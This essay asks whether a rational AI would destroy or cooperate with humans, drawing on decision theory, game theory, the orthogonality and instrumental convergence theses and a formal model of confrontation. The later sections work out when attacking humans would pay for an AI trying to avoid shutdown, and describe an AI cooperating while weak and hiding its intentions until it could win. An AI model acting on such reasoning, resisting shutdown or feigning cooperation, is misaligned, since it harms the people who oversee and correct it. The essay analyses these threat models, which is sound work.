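# Would a Rational AI Destroy Humans or Cooperate with Them? What the Assumption of Rationality Does and Does Not Settle

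## The question and the meaning of "rational"

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a very capable AI would treat humans if it did not share their aims. One side argues from economics. War is risky and destroys resources, so two parties who can communicate and who know roughly what they would lose by fighting do better to bargain. On this view, an AI that reasons well would rather trade with humans than fight them, even if it did not like them. Firms and countries usually trade with, rather than fight, strangers whose interests they do not share.

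The common reply also assumes an AI that reasons well, but leads to the opposite conclusion. An AI with no interest in human beings would use land, energy and matter for its own ends, and people would be in the way. Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, shortly before his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, that in that case people "tend to die as a side effect". The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the same conclusion for an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity, and addresses the objection that such an AI has no reason to go out of its way to kill anyone.

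Optimists and pessimists both call the AI rational, but they imagine different things. Optimists imagine a prudent trader that considers what it could lose in a fight, while pessimists imagine a single-minded optimiser that cares only about its own project. The word "rational" alone doesn't support either picture, because each includes assumptions about what the AI wants and believes.

### What a rational agent is

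A rational agent is one that chooses the option that best serves its goals, given its beliefs. To describe such an agent, we have to specify its goals, its beliefs, and the rule it uses to choose based on them. An agent may want some things only as a means to others, as most people want money. A final goal is something it wants for its own sake.

When the agent is unsure what will happen, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's goals. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the agent gives it, and add up the results:

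EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* uses the term "maximising conception of rationality" for the view that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The utilities and probabilities are the agent's own, so an agent with false beliefs can follow this rule perfectly and still do harm.

Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse, and its only final goal is to maximize the weight of tomatoes it grows. The old watering schedule is certain to yield 100 kg. A new schedule might yield 160 kg, or it might waterlog the roots and yield only 20 kg. If the AI gives the good result a probability of 0.7, the new schedule's expected yield is 0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 20 = 118 kg, so a rational AI switches. If it gives the good result a probability of only 0.5, the expected yield is 90 kg, and it keeps the old schedule. Now suppose the probability is 0.7 again,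 but the AI's goal is to fill an order for 80 kg and it has no use for any more. The same rule of choice now favors the old schedule, which is certain to fill the order, while the new one has a 0.7 chance of filling it.

Suppose next that the AI again wants as many tomatoes as possible, and that the new schedule would flood the neighbour's cellar. The AI gives no weight to the flooding itself. But if there is an even chance that the neighbour would respond by cutting off the water, killing the whole crop, the expected value of the new schedule falls from 118 to 59 and the AI rejects it. This may look like consideration to the neighbour, but it lasts only as long as the neighbour can cut off the water.

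Not everyone accepts maximising as the standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several doubts. People who seem perfectly rational settle for what is good enough when they know something better is available, they stick to plans instead of recalculating at every step, and some of them care more about avoiding bad outcomes than maximising allows. Defenders answer that the theory is flexible enough to cover such cases. But if an observer infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour, almost anything the agent does will count as maximising something, so neither "a rational AI would cooperate" nor "a rational AI would kill everyone" predicts anything. Making a prediction requires specifying what the AI wants before looking at what it does.

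### Rational means and reasonable ends

The rationality discussed so far is what philosophers call instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes it as taking necessary and effective means to one's ends, as when someone who has decided to give up smoking stops buying cigarettes. An agent can fail at this without being mistaken about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* repeats the philosopher John Broome's example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames kill him.

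In a richer sense of the word, a rational being also wants things that are worth wanting. Immanuel Kant thought that rationality required obedience to the moral law as well as skill in choosing means. *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. If he intends to press it, his desires, beliefs and intentions are fully coherent. He ought to press it on a theory that derives reasons from the agent's strongest desires, but presumably not on one that derives them from what has value. Kant's own examples were a doctor and a poisoner, who are incoherent in the same way if they shrink from the means their purposes require.

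In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses an example from Derek Parfit to argue that forecasts about AI should use the instrumental sense of "rational". A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. The man may still be superb at prediction and planning, and anyone trying to predict his actions needs to take both his planning and his odd preference into account, whether or not the preference is rational. The same applies to a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, since people who call it unreasonable would still have to deal with it.

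This does not settle whether a mind that reasons well enough would come to want better things. People who hold the orthogonality thesis think it would not have to, because they believe almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Intelligence is closely related to instrumental rationality, and Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" to mean roughly that. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better term, since what matters is whether the agent can reach its goals in general situations. It still helps to distinguish the two. Intelligence is how much an agent can work out, such as how many options it finds and how far ahead it can predict, while rationality is whether its choice fits what it wants and believes. A trivial program that always picks the better of two options is rational in a small way but hardly intelligent. Conversely,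 Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

Neither word implies morality, though Armstrong reports that the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is "surprisingly common". Nor does either word imply sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and an agent can apparently have goals without it. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. Because the test depends only on outcomes, a system could pass it without feeling anything.

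### When the other side is choosing too

Because humans plan, an agent dealing with them has to estimate what they will do while they make the same estimate about it. Game theory is the study of such choices, and two of its terms are essential here. A dominant strategy is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

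The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess. In the general version, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

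| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is Row's dominant strategy, and Column's too because the game is symmetric. Two rational players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is unstable because either player can gain 2 by defecting. Any other four payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

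Two players who each pursue their goals rationally may both achieve less than they could have, even if neither is selfish, because the payoffs can measure success at any goal, including a charitable one. The same problem can arise when both would gain from a trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and each decides whether to hand over a cap. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same is true of Rose, so two people who both want the swap can fail to make it. Markets need some way around this, such as a contract or the expectation of dealing with the same shopkeeper again.

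Both players can end up defecting even if only one of them would gain by exploiting a cooperator. If Column's payoff for exploiting a cooperative Row drops from 5 to 2, Column would rather cooperate with a cooperative Row and get 3. But Row still does better by defecting, whatever Column does. Column knows this, and so defects to get 1 instead of 0.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can change which strategies are rational. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show that defection is irrational in a single round. He added that when the game has no fixed end, cooperating until the other side defects, and then never again, can be an equilibrium. These points don't establish that humans and an AI would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they do show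 that rational sides will not necessarily have peace just because both would be better off with it.

### Four outcomes, two words

"Destroy" and "cooperate" are too coarse for the arguments people build on them, so four outcomes need separate names. Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans survive, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. Being left alone means that the AI neither harms nor helps humans. Collaboration means that humans and the AI work together or trade, and both benefit.

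An argument for one of these is often weak support for another. Soares's side effect leads to extinction, even without a war. The central step in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* is that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, meaning AI goals that differ from what humans want of the AI. Someone could accept that step and still expect everyone alive to live out their natural lives. The idea that an indifferent AI would have no reason to bother with people offers hope of being left alone, but gives no reason to expect trade.

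The economic argument is the most prone to this slide. Even if it shows that a rational AI would prefer a settlement to a war, the weaker party to a settlement can still end up worse off than before, and bad enough terms would disempower it. A rational AI may also avoid war without cooperating, because it sees no benefit in working with humans.

### The optimistic argument in five premises

The case for cooperation needs something like the following premises, which are a reconstruction and not any single author's wording. "Attack" here means any attempt by either side to permanently disempower the other. Humans who shut an AI down, or retrain it to have other goals, are attacking it in this sense.

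1. A rational AI's goals would not be opposed to human welfare.
2. Attacking humans would cost the AI more than it gained.
3. Where both sides gain from peace, rational sides reach it and keep it.
4. The AI would judge the facts correctly.
5. An advanced AI would be rational.

The conclusion is that an advanced AI would cooperate with humans.

Optimists rely on different premises. An economist can drop the premise about goals, assume that humans and the AI have nothing in common, and base the case on what the AI would lose by attacking and the possibility of a bargain. Someone who expects great intelligence to bring goodwill relies on the premise about goals and hardly needs to weigh the gains and losses of war. Both must assume that the AI is rational and has its facts right.

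The argument also risks equivocating on "rational". The claim that a rational AI's goals would not be opposed to human welfare is most plausible in the richer sense, which requires reasonable ends. But the claim that an advanced AI would be rational is most plausible in the instrumental sense, because skill at reaching goals is much of what people mean by calling an AI advanced. If "rational" has a different meaning in each claim, the two claims together don't support the conclusion. The premise about peace is also false as a general law, since the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, so its defenders have to show that dealings between humans and an AI would be different. The following sections test the five premises in turn.

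## Whether rationality settles what an agent wants

The optimistic argument begins with the premise that a rational AI's goals would not conflict with human welfare. People who accept this premise think that reasoning well affects what an agent wants, not only how it pursues its goals. Proponents of the orthogonality thesis deny this.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, each point represents a combination of the two. If the thesis is true, an agent could have almost any of these combinations.

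Bostrom claims that "more or less any" level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any goal. The qualifier allows for a few exceptions, none of which involves morality. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with whatever makes the agent's decisions, which may require some intelligence. And an intelligent agent that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

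Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects humans. The thesis is therefore not a forecast, though people sometimes use it as one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating this possibility as a likelihood exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The objection is fair against anyone who infers a probable catastrophe from the thesis alone. But the optimist's premise is about every rational AI, so one possible exception is enough to refute it. An optimist could instead claim that a rational AI would probably have harmless goals, but that claim needs evidence about how people build AIs.

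The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Someone who learns that their soup is poisoned puts down the spoon only because they want to live. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including moral facts, and still want what it wanted before.

Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its construction might even be so alien that it steers events towards a goal without having anything that corresponds to a human belief or desire.

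### Which goals a clever machine could have

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false "taken literally". The exceptions include goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. They also include goals that are too unwieldy. An agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is, or five planets' worth of material to write it down, can't function as an intelligent being. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

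Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal someone gives it. Any measurable goal can supply the signal. AIXI cannot be run, so Armstrong imagines giving such an agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and serve some goal G. If the design succeeds, a clever machine with goal G is possible, even though the agent that designed it is not.

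Someone who denies that a rational agent could have any goal has to believe that there is some goal no efficient machine could ever pursue, even if a rich society spent a million years trying to build one. They also have to believe that the society could not pursue that goal effectively itself. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it is hard to see why a determined civilisation could not get good at it.

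Armstrong also considers an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions accurately. If it were connected to an ordinary AI that wants paperclips, the ordinary AI could ask what would happen under each of its plans and pick the one that would produce the most paperclips. The pair would then act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. A critic could reply that a mind good enough to be an oracle would care how others used its answers, and would refuse or lie. That position is consistent, but it implies that nobody can build a reliable oracle. The critic would also have to explain why an AI would lose its skill at predicting consequences when its goal changes.

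These arguments are weaker when applied to the machines people will actually build. Armstrong says they make the thesis more likely for those machines but don't prove it, and he allows that some kinds of goal may be out of reach. He thinks it much less likely that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, because designers with their own purposes would notice such a drift and work against it. And if AIs do tend to miss the goals their makers intended, they could as easily end up with widely different goals as with similar ones.

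Human history is a poor guide here, although both sides appeal to it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, summarizing his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician turned bomber Ted Kaczynski. But all these examples are human, and nearly all humans start with some concern for others. More knowledge may help them act on that concern, but it doesn't follow that knowledge would create the concern in something that began without it.

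### From moral facts to moral behaviour

The most direct argument against the thesis goes as follows.

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would learn these facts.
3. An agent that knows what it morally ought to do is moved to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would not wrongly harm humans.

Philosophers call the belief in such facts moral realism, and the view that moral judgment motivates is internalism. Someone can hold either view without the other, though people often confuse them. A realist may think that some people know what is right and don't care. Someone who thinks moral judgments motivate because they express feelings is an internalist, and may also think there are no moral facts.

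The argument needs both moral realism and internalism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards its denial. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. A minority view may still be true, but it is a weak basis for confidence that AI will be safe.

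Critics of the orthogonality thesis ask why, if there are moral facts, a superintelligence would fail to discover them. They point out that a machine able to take over the world would know calculus and logic, whose truths nobody can see or touch either. One difference is that mistakes in mathematics tend to show, because they lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as a collapsed bridge. A mistaken morality can be perfectly consistent and may never cause a failure of that kind.

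Dung discusses a more empirical argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. Citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, builders of a highly intelligent system might find it hard to leave out moral sensitivity. Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral, so his argument is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom worded it. But if he is right about how minds develop, an immoral superintelligence would be unlikely, which would matter more in practice than whether one is possible.

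Dung grants that a superintelligence would be the best moral reasoner and could write better ethics papers than any human, but it would not have to care about the answers. To infer moral behaviour from moral knowledge, the critic needs a strong form of internalism, the view that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

The usual test case for internalism is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but has no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists don't normally deny that such people exist, only that their statements are genuine moral judgments, because they think such judgments must motivate the person who makes them. Dung applies this to an AI that declares killing to be wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such an AI and implies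 only that it was not making a sincere moral judgment, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

An internalist could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgment lacks some knowledge, and so is not superintelligent. That may be right, but the machine could still plan, persuade and build better than any human, and those are the abilities people fear.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might be neither in the required sense. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. An AI that judges it ought to spare a town might be slightly moved by that judgment but want the land much more.

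### Whether a goal can be irrational

Kantians try to derive morality from what it is to act for reasons at all, without assuming that moral facts exist out in the world. Armstrong mentions a well-known attempt by the philosopher Alan Gewirth as a source of the belief that AIs would be moral. Gewirth argued that an agent with any purpose needs freedom and some well-being to pursue it, and must therefore claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Humans are too, so to be consistent it must grant them the same right.

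If this argument works, it applies even to a paperclip maximiser, since it assumes nothing about what the agent's goal is. The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser can recognise that it will make fewer paperclips if humans interfere, and try to stop them, without believing that they ought not to interfere. It then makes no claim that consistency could force it to extend to others. A Kantian may reply that such a machine is not a full agent and does not act for reasons in the proper sense. That would preserve the link between rationality and morality, but make it much less obvious that the AIs people build will be rational.

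In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The case is a cleaner test of whether a goal can be irrational, because no one else's interests are involved. The man knows that the pain will be just as bad and just as much his own, and that Tuesday is only a conventional label, so his indifference doesn't come from a factual mistake. Most people who hear about him still think something is wrong with him. If he is irrational, then ends can be irrational, and Hume was wrong to confine reason to means.

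Even if Parfit is right about that, it is unclear what would cure the man. He isn't missing any information and his preferences are consistent, so neither learning more nor looking for contradictions would help. Suffering wouldn't make him want a cure either, because while he suffers on one Tuesday he remains indifferent to the next. He fails to respond to an obvious reason. A critic of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that great intelligence includes responding to such reasons, whereas Bostrom thinks a brilliant planner could fail to.

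Some critics see instrumental rationality as one part of a general ability to reason. They would no more expect a superintelligence to have that part alone than to reason well about everything except black holes. They add that people have come to reject some of the desires they have because evolution shaped them to reproduce. These arguments give some reason to think that such an AI is unlikely. But a mind that reasoned badly about black holes would make false predictions, and those failures would give it a reason to correct itself. An AI could be indifferent to people without mispredicting anything they do, so its indifference need not give it a similar reason to change.

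### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the pessimists also equivocate. They reconstruct the standard case for AI risk from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (orthogonality). They say that people who defend the prospect of superintelligence mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while people who defend orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

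Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. General intelligence as humans have it includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of such reflection. Instrumental intelligence, by contrast, can be limited to a narrow domain. A chess program can play better than any human yet have no information about anything beyond the board, and superhuman Go programs have not endangered anyone. Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument is unsound, though they accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very serious damage.

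Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. The Go programs are harmless because they can do so little, which supports his view more than his opponents'. A system that could also persuade, engineer and plan in the wider world would be dangerous whether or not it questioned its goal.

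Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that it could certainly consider this idea but may not accept it, since higher intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods. For an agent that measures everything by games won, it is false that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal. This assumes that "better" means "better for the agent's goal". A moral realist will reject this assumption, and Häggström admits that realism leaves part of the question unsettled.

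### Why an agent would keep its goal

Even if an AI can reconsider its final goal, that ability does not give it a motive to change the goal, because it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It still wants paperclips at that moment, so it asks which choice will lead to more of them, and the answer is nearly always to keep its current goal. Dung compares such an AI to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the opposing side, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

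In some cases, though, a rational agent has reason to change its own goals, and some of these cases bear on cooperation. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI that can read its code. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, about the size of a mountain. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. On the usual theories of rational choice, the maximiser should rewrite its own goal. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It might then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. An agent without kindness could become trustworthy in this way, but only if others can inspect its goals and it gains enough from their trust.

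People do seem to change their deepest goals, often with nothing to gain by it. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and air, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Häggström thinks people try out different aims because they don't know clearly what they want. Neither explanation is fully convincing, since some people give up comfort or safety for a cause they once cared nothing about. The argument for stable goals works best for an agent that judges every change against one definite goal. An AI with vague or conflicting aims might drift as people do, but it would not come to care about humans without some further influence.

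What an AI system wants also depends on how people make it. In reinforcement learning, engineers set a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at getting a high score. Dung observes that this works for almost any reward function. Game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways nobody intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely, without learning that this is a silly way to play. In these systems, skill and goal vary separately, much as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward function could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. It is also uncertain whether a trained system wants what its reward function measures or something else that was correlated with it during training.

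### What people expect of clever machines

Why does a link between intelligence and goodness seem natural if it is so doubtful? In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies with a total of 3,895 participants, mainly British. In one design, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whom experts had supposedly rated very high or very low in intelligence or in morality. In another, the AI or Tom started low and then improved drastically after a breakthrough, which in Tom's case was medical. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or Tom to be.

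Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was OmegaAI or Tom. This would be reasonable if they meant only that it would understand morality better, so later studies measured moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, separately from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. Their instructions also defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these are. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to have better motives. When OmegaAI became more intelligent, ratings of its moral motivation rose by about 1.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for Tom.

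In the last study, Myers and Everett asked participants directly how much a leap in intelligence would change each trait. For the AI, the average answer was 1.25 standard deviations above "no change" for moral competence and 0.92 for moral motivation. Participants expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the nine studies, so they don't show that people simply think smarter AI is safer.

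Participants were judging short written descriptions of imaginary agents, and people in another country might answer differently. Some participants may have assumed that responsible developers would make sure a more intelligent AI behaved well. There is some support for that assumption, since more capable models do currently tend to match human moral judgments better, which Myers and Everett attribute largely to deliberate safety training. The findings suggest that many people will find the optimist's premise plausible before hearing an argument for it, but they don't bear on whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

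### A moral AI might not put humans first

If all the objections fail, and a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it, the outcome for humans depends on what is right. Häggström mentions two ways to measure the badness of killing everyone that don't depend on an AI's own goal. One is to count violations of the Ten Commandments, and an AI that went by this count would have a clear reason to let people live. The other is to add up the world's pleasure and subtract its suffering. An AI that went by this total would have to count the suffering of farm animals, and it might find that minds happier than ours could use the same land and energy.

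Dung acknowledges that the morally best course might include the end of humanity, as do Müller and Cannon. Dung adds that people probably ought not to resist in that case. That may be correct as ethics, but it leaves readers without the reassurance the optimist's premise seemed to offer, that a rational AI would let humans live.

A milder possibility is that a moral AI decides humans govern themselves badly, with terrible results for one another and for other animals, and makes the important decisions for them. Whether this would be right depends on how much self-government is worth compared with welfare, which moral philosophers have never agreed on.

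## When attacking humans would serve an AI's goal

An AI that is indifferent to people would refrain from attacking them only if it would lose more than it gained by attacking. The second premise of the optimistic argument is that it would lose more, and the argument depends more on this premise if a rational AI could want almost anything. The simplest way to test the premise is to consider the AI's choice alone, treating what humans do as a fixed risk, and then see what changes when humans can respond.

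### Means that serve most goals

Some things are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include tendencies to survive, keep the same goals and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of almost anything else they want.

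A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may place no value on its own existence. But it can calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It may not need to protect any particular computer, because software can copy itself, and Bostrom thinks such an agent might care less about its own survival than about whether something with the same goal carries on.

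With good enough technology, an agent can use resources such as matter and energy for almost any purpose, including building faster computers, backups and defences. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use materials from elsewhere to work out the best arrangement of that region and to guard it. Bostrom adds that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, and that equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything within an agent's reach.

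An AI could have reason to attack humans without being hostile to them. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI with the goal of making paperclips could make some from the atoms in human bodies, so every person it leaves alive means fewer paperclips. Caplan agreed but didn't share Yudkowsky's alarm, partly because he doubted that AIs would rapidly become far more capable than people. Some readers of the exchange objected that space has far more matter and energy than the Earth, so conquering humanity would be an inefficient way to get them. This objection weakens the argument that an AI would have reason to attack humans for resources. It does less to weaken the argument that an AI would have reason to attack them to ensure its own survival, because an AI bound for space would have to start on Earth, where humans could still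 stop it.

On Bostrom's account, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might help people while that produced more digits, but destroy them once it expected destroying them to produce more.

### A model of the choice

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when attacking humans would serve an AI's goal. In this preprint's model, the AI earns a reward r at each time step. While humans are in control, they shut the AI down permanently with probability p at each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead attack and take a one-time loss of C. The attack always succeeds, and afterwards the AI earns r at every step with no risk of shutdown. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience, so a reward one step away counts g times as much as the same reward now.

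If the AI cooperates, it earns r now. It has a 1 − p chance of still running at the next step, so that step is worth g(1 − p)r, the one after is worth g²(1 − p)²r, and so on. The sum is

Cooperate = r / (1 − g(1 − p))

If the AI attacks, it pays C and earns nothing during the first step, then collects gr + g²r + g³r and so on, without end:

Attack = gr / (1 − g) − C

With g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50.25r and attacking is worth 99r − C. Attacking is therefore better if C is below about 48.7r. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a one per cent risk. The table gives values for several agents, with r = 1. The first five rows are cases from the preprint, and the last is added for comparison.

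| Patience (g) | Shutdown chance per step (p) | Cost of attack (C) | Value of cooperating | Value of attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 50.25 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 50.25 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 3 | 5.26 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5 | 5.26 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 | 9 |

An AI with g = 0.9 would attack at a cost of 3 to escape a ten per cent risk of shutdown, but if the risk were one per cent, it would not attack even at zero cost. Saklakov shows that when the cost C is zero, the AI is indifferent between attacking and not attacking at g = (1 − √p)/(1 − p), where p is the risk of shutdown. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.91.

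When a free attack fails to benefit the AI, the only reason is that the AI loses one step's reward while carrying it out. If it kept earning rewards during the attack, a free attack would benefit it at any level of patience above zero, so 0.91 is not a safe level. The figures also depend on how long a step is. If a step is a day, an AI with g = 0.99 values a reward ten weeks away only half as much as the same reward now, which is very impatient for an agent with long-term plans.

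### When the attack might fail

The assumption that every attack succeeds favours attacking. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q, failure leaves the AI with nothing, and C = 0. For the AI with g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, attacking is worth 99qr, which exceeds 50.25r only if q is above about 51 per cent. If the attempt also reduces the AI's payoff by 20r whether or not it works, q must be above about 71 per cent.

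This threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers. If humans cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, cooperating becomes worth about 91r, and an AI that would lose nothing in the fighting itself needs a 92 per cent chance of success to attack. If the chance of shutdown stays at 1 per cent but the AI's patience rises to 0.999, cooperating is also worth about 91r, but a successful attack is worth 999r, so a success chance of just over 9 per cent is enough. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real system. In the model, a patient enough AI would attack even with a very small chance of success, because it compares a limited time under human control with an almost endless time free of it.

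Saklakov's AI either attacks at once or never attacks, because its chances of winning stay the same. An AI that expects to grow stronger could also cooperate now and attack later. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 90 per cent chance in ten steps' time. With g = 0.99, p = 0.01 and no other losses, attacking now is worth about 40r, never attacking is worth 50r, and cooperating for ten steps before attacking is worth 82r. The AI would be peaceful throughout those ten steps, so its good record would be weak evidence that it would stay peaceful. Yudkowsky similarly told Caplan that an AI of this kind would hide its intentions until it was almost certain of victory.

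The model also assumes that the AI does equally well without humans. If the AI relied on them for electricity or repairs, its reward would fall after defeating them. In the case with g = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0, even an attack that is certain to succeed leaves the AI no better off if it cuts the reward per step roughly in half.

### Whether a peace could last

Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by attacking humans who trust it, humans who foresee this will try to shut it down first, much as in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where only one player gains by exploiting the other. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace once the AI loses nothing by attacking.

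This conclusion doesn't quite hold when the AI would neither gain nor lose by attacking. Peace is still an equilibrium on the usual definition, though a fragile one, since the AI has no reason to switch and humans facing a cooperative AI do better to trust it. If the AI would lose by attacking, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because each side may still strike out of fear that the other will.

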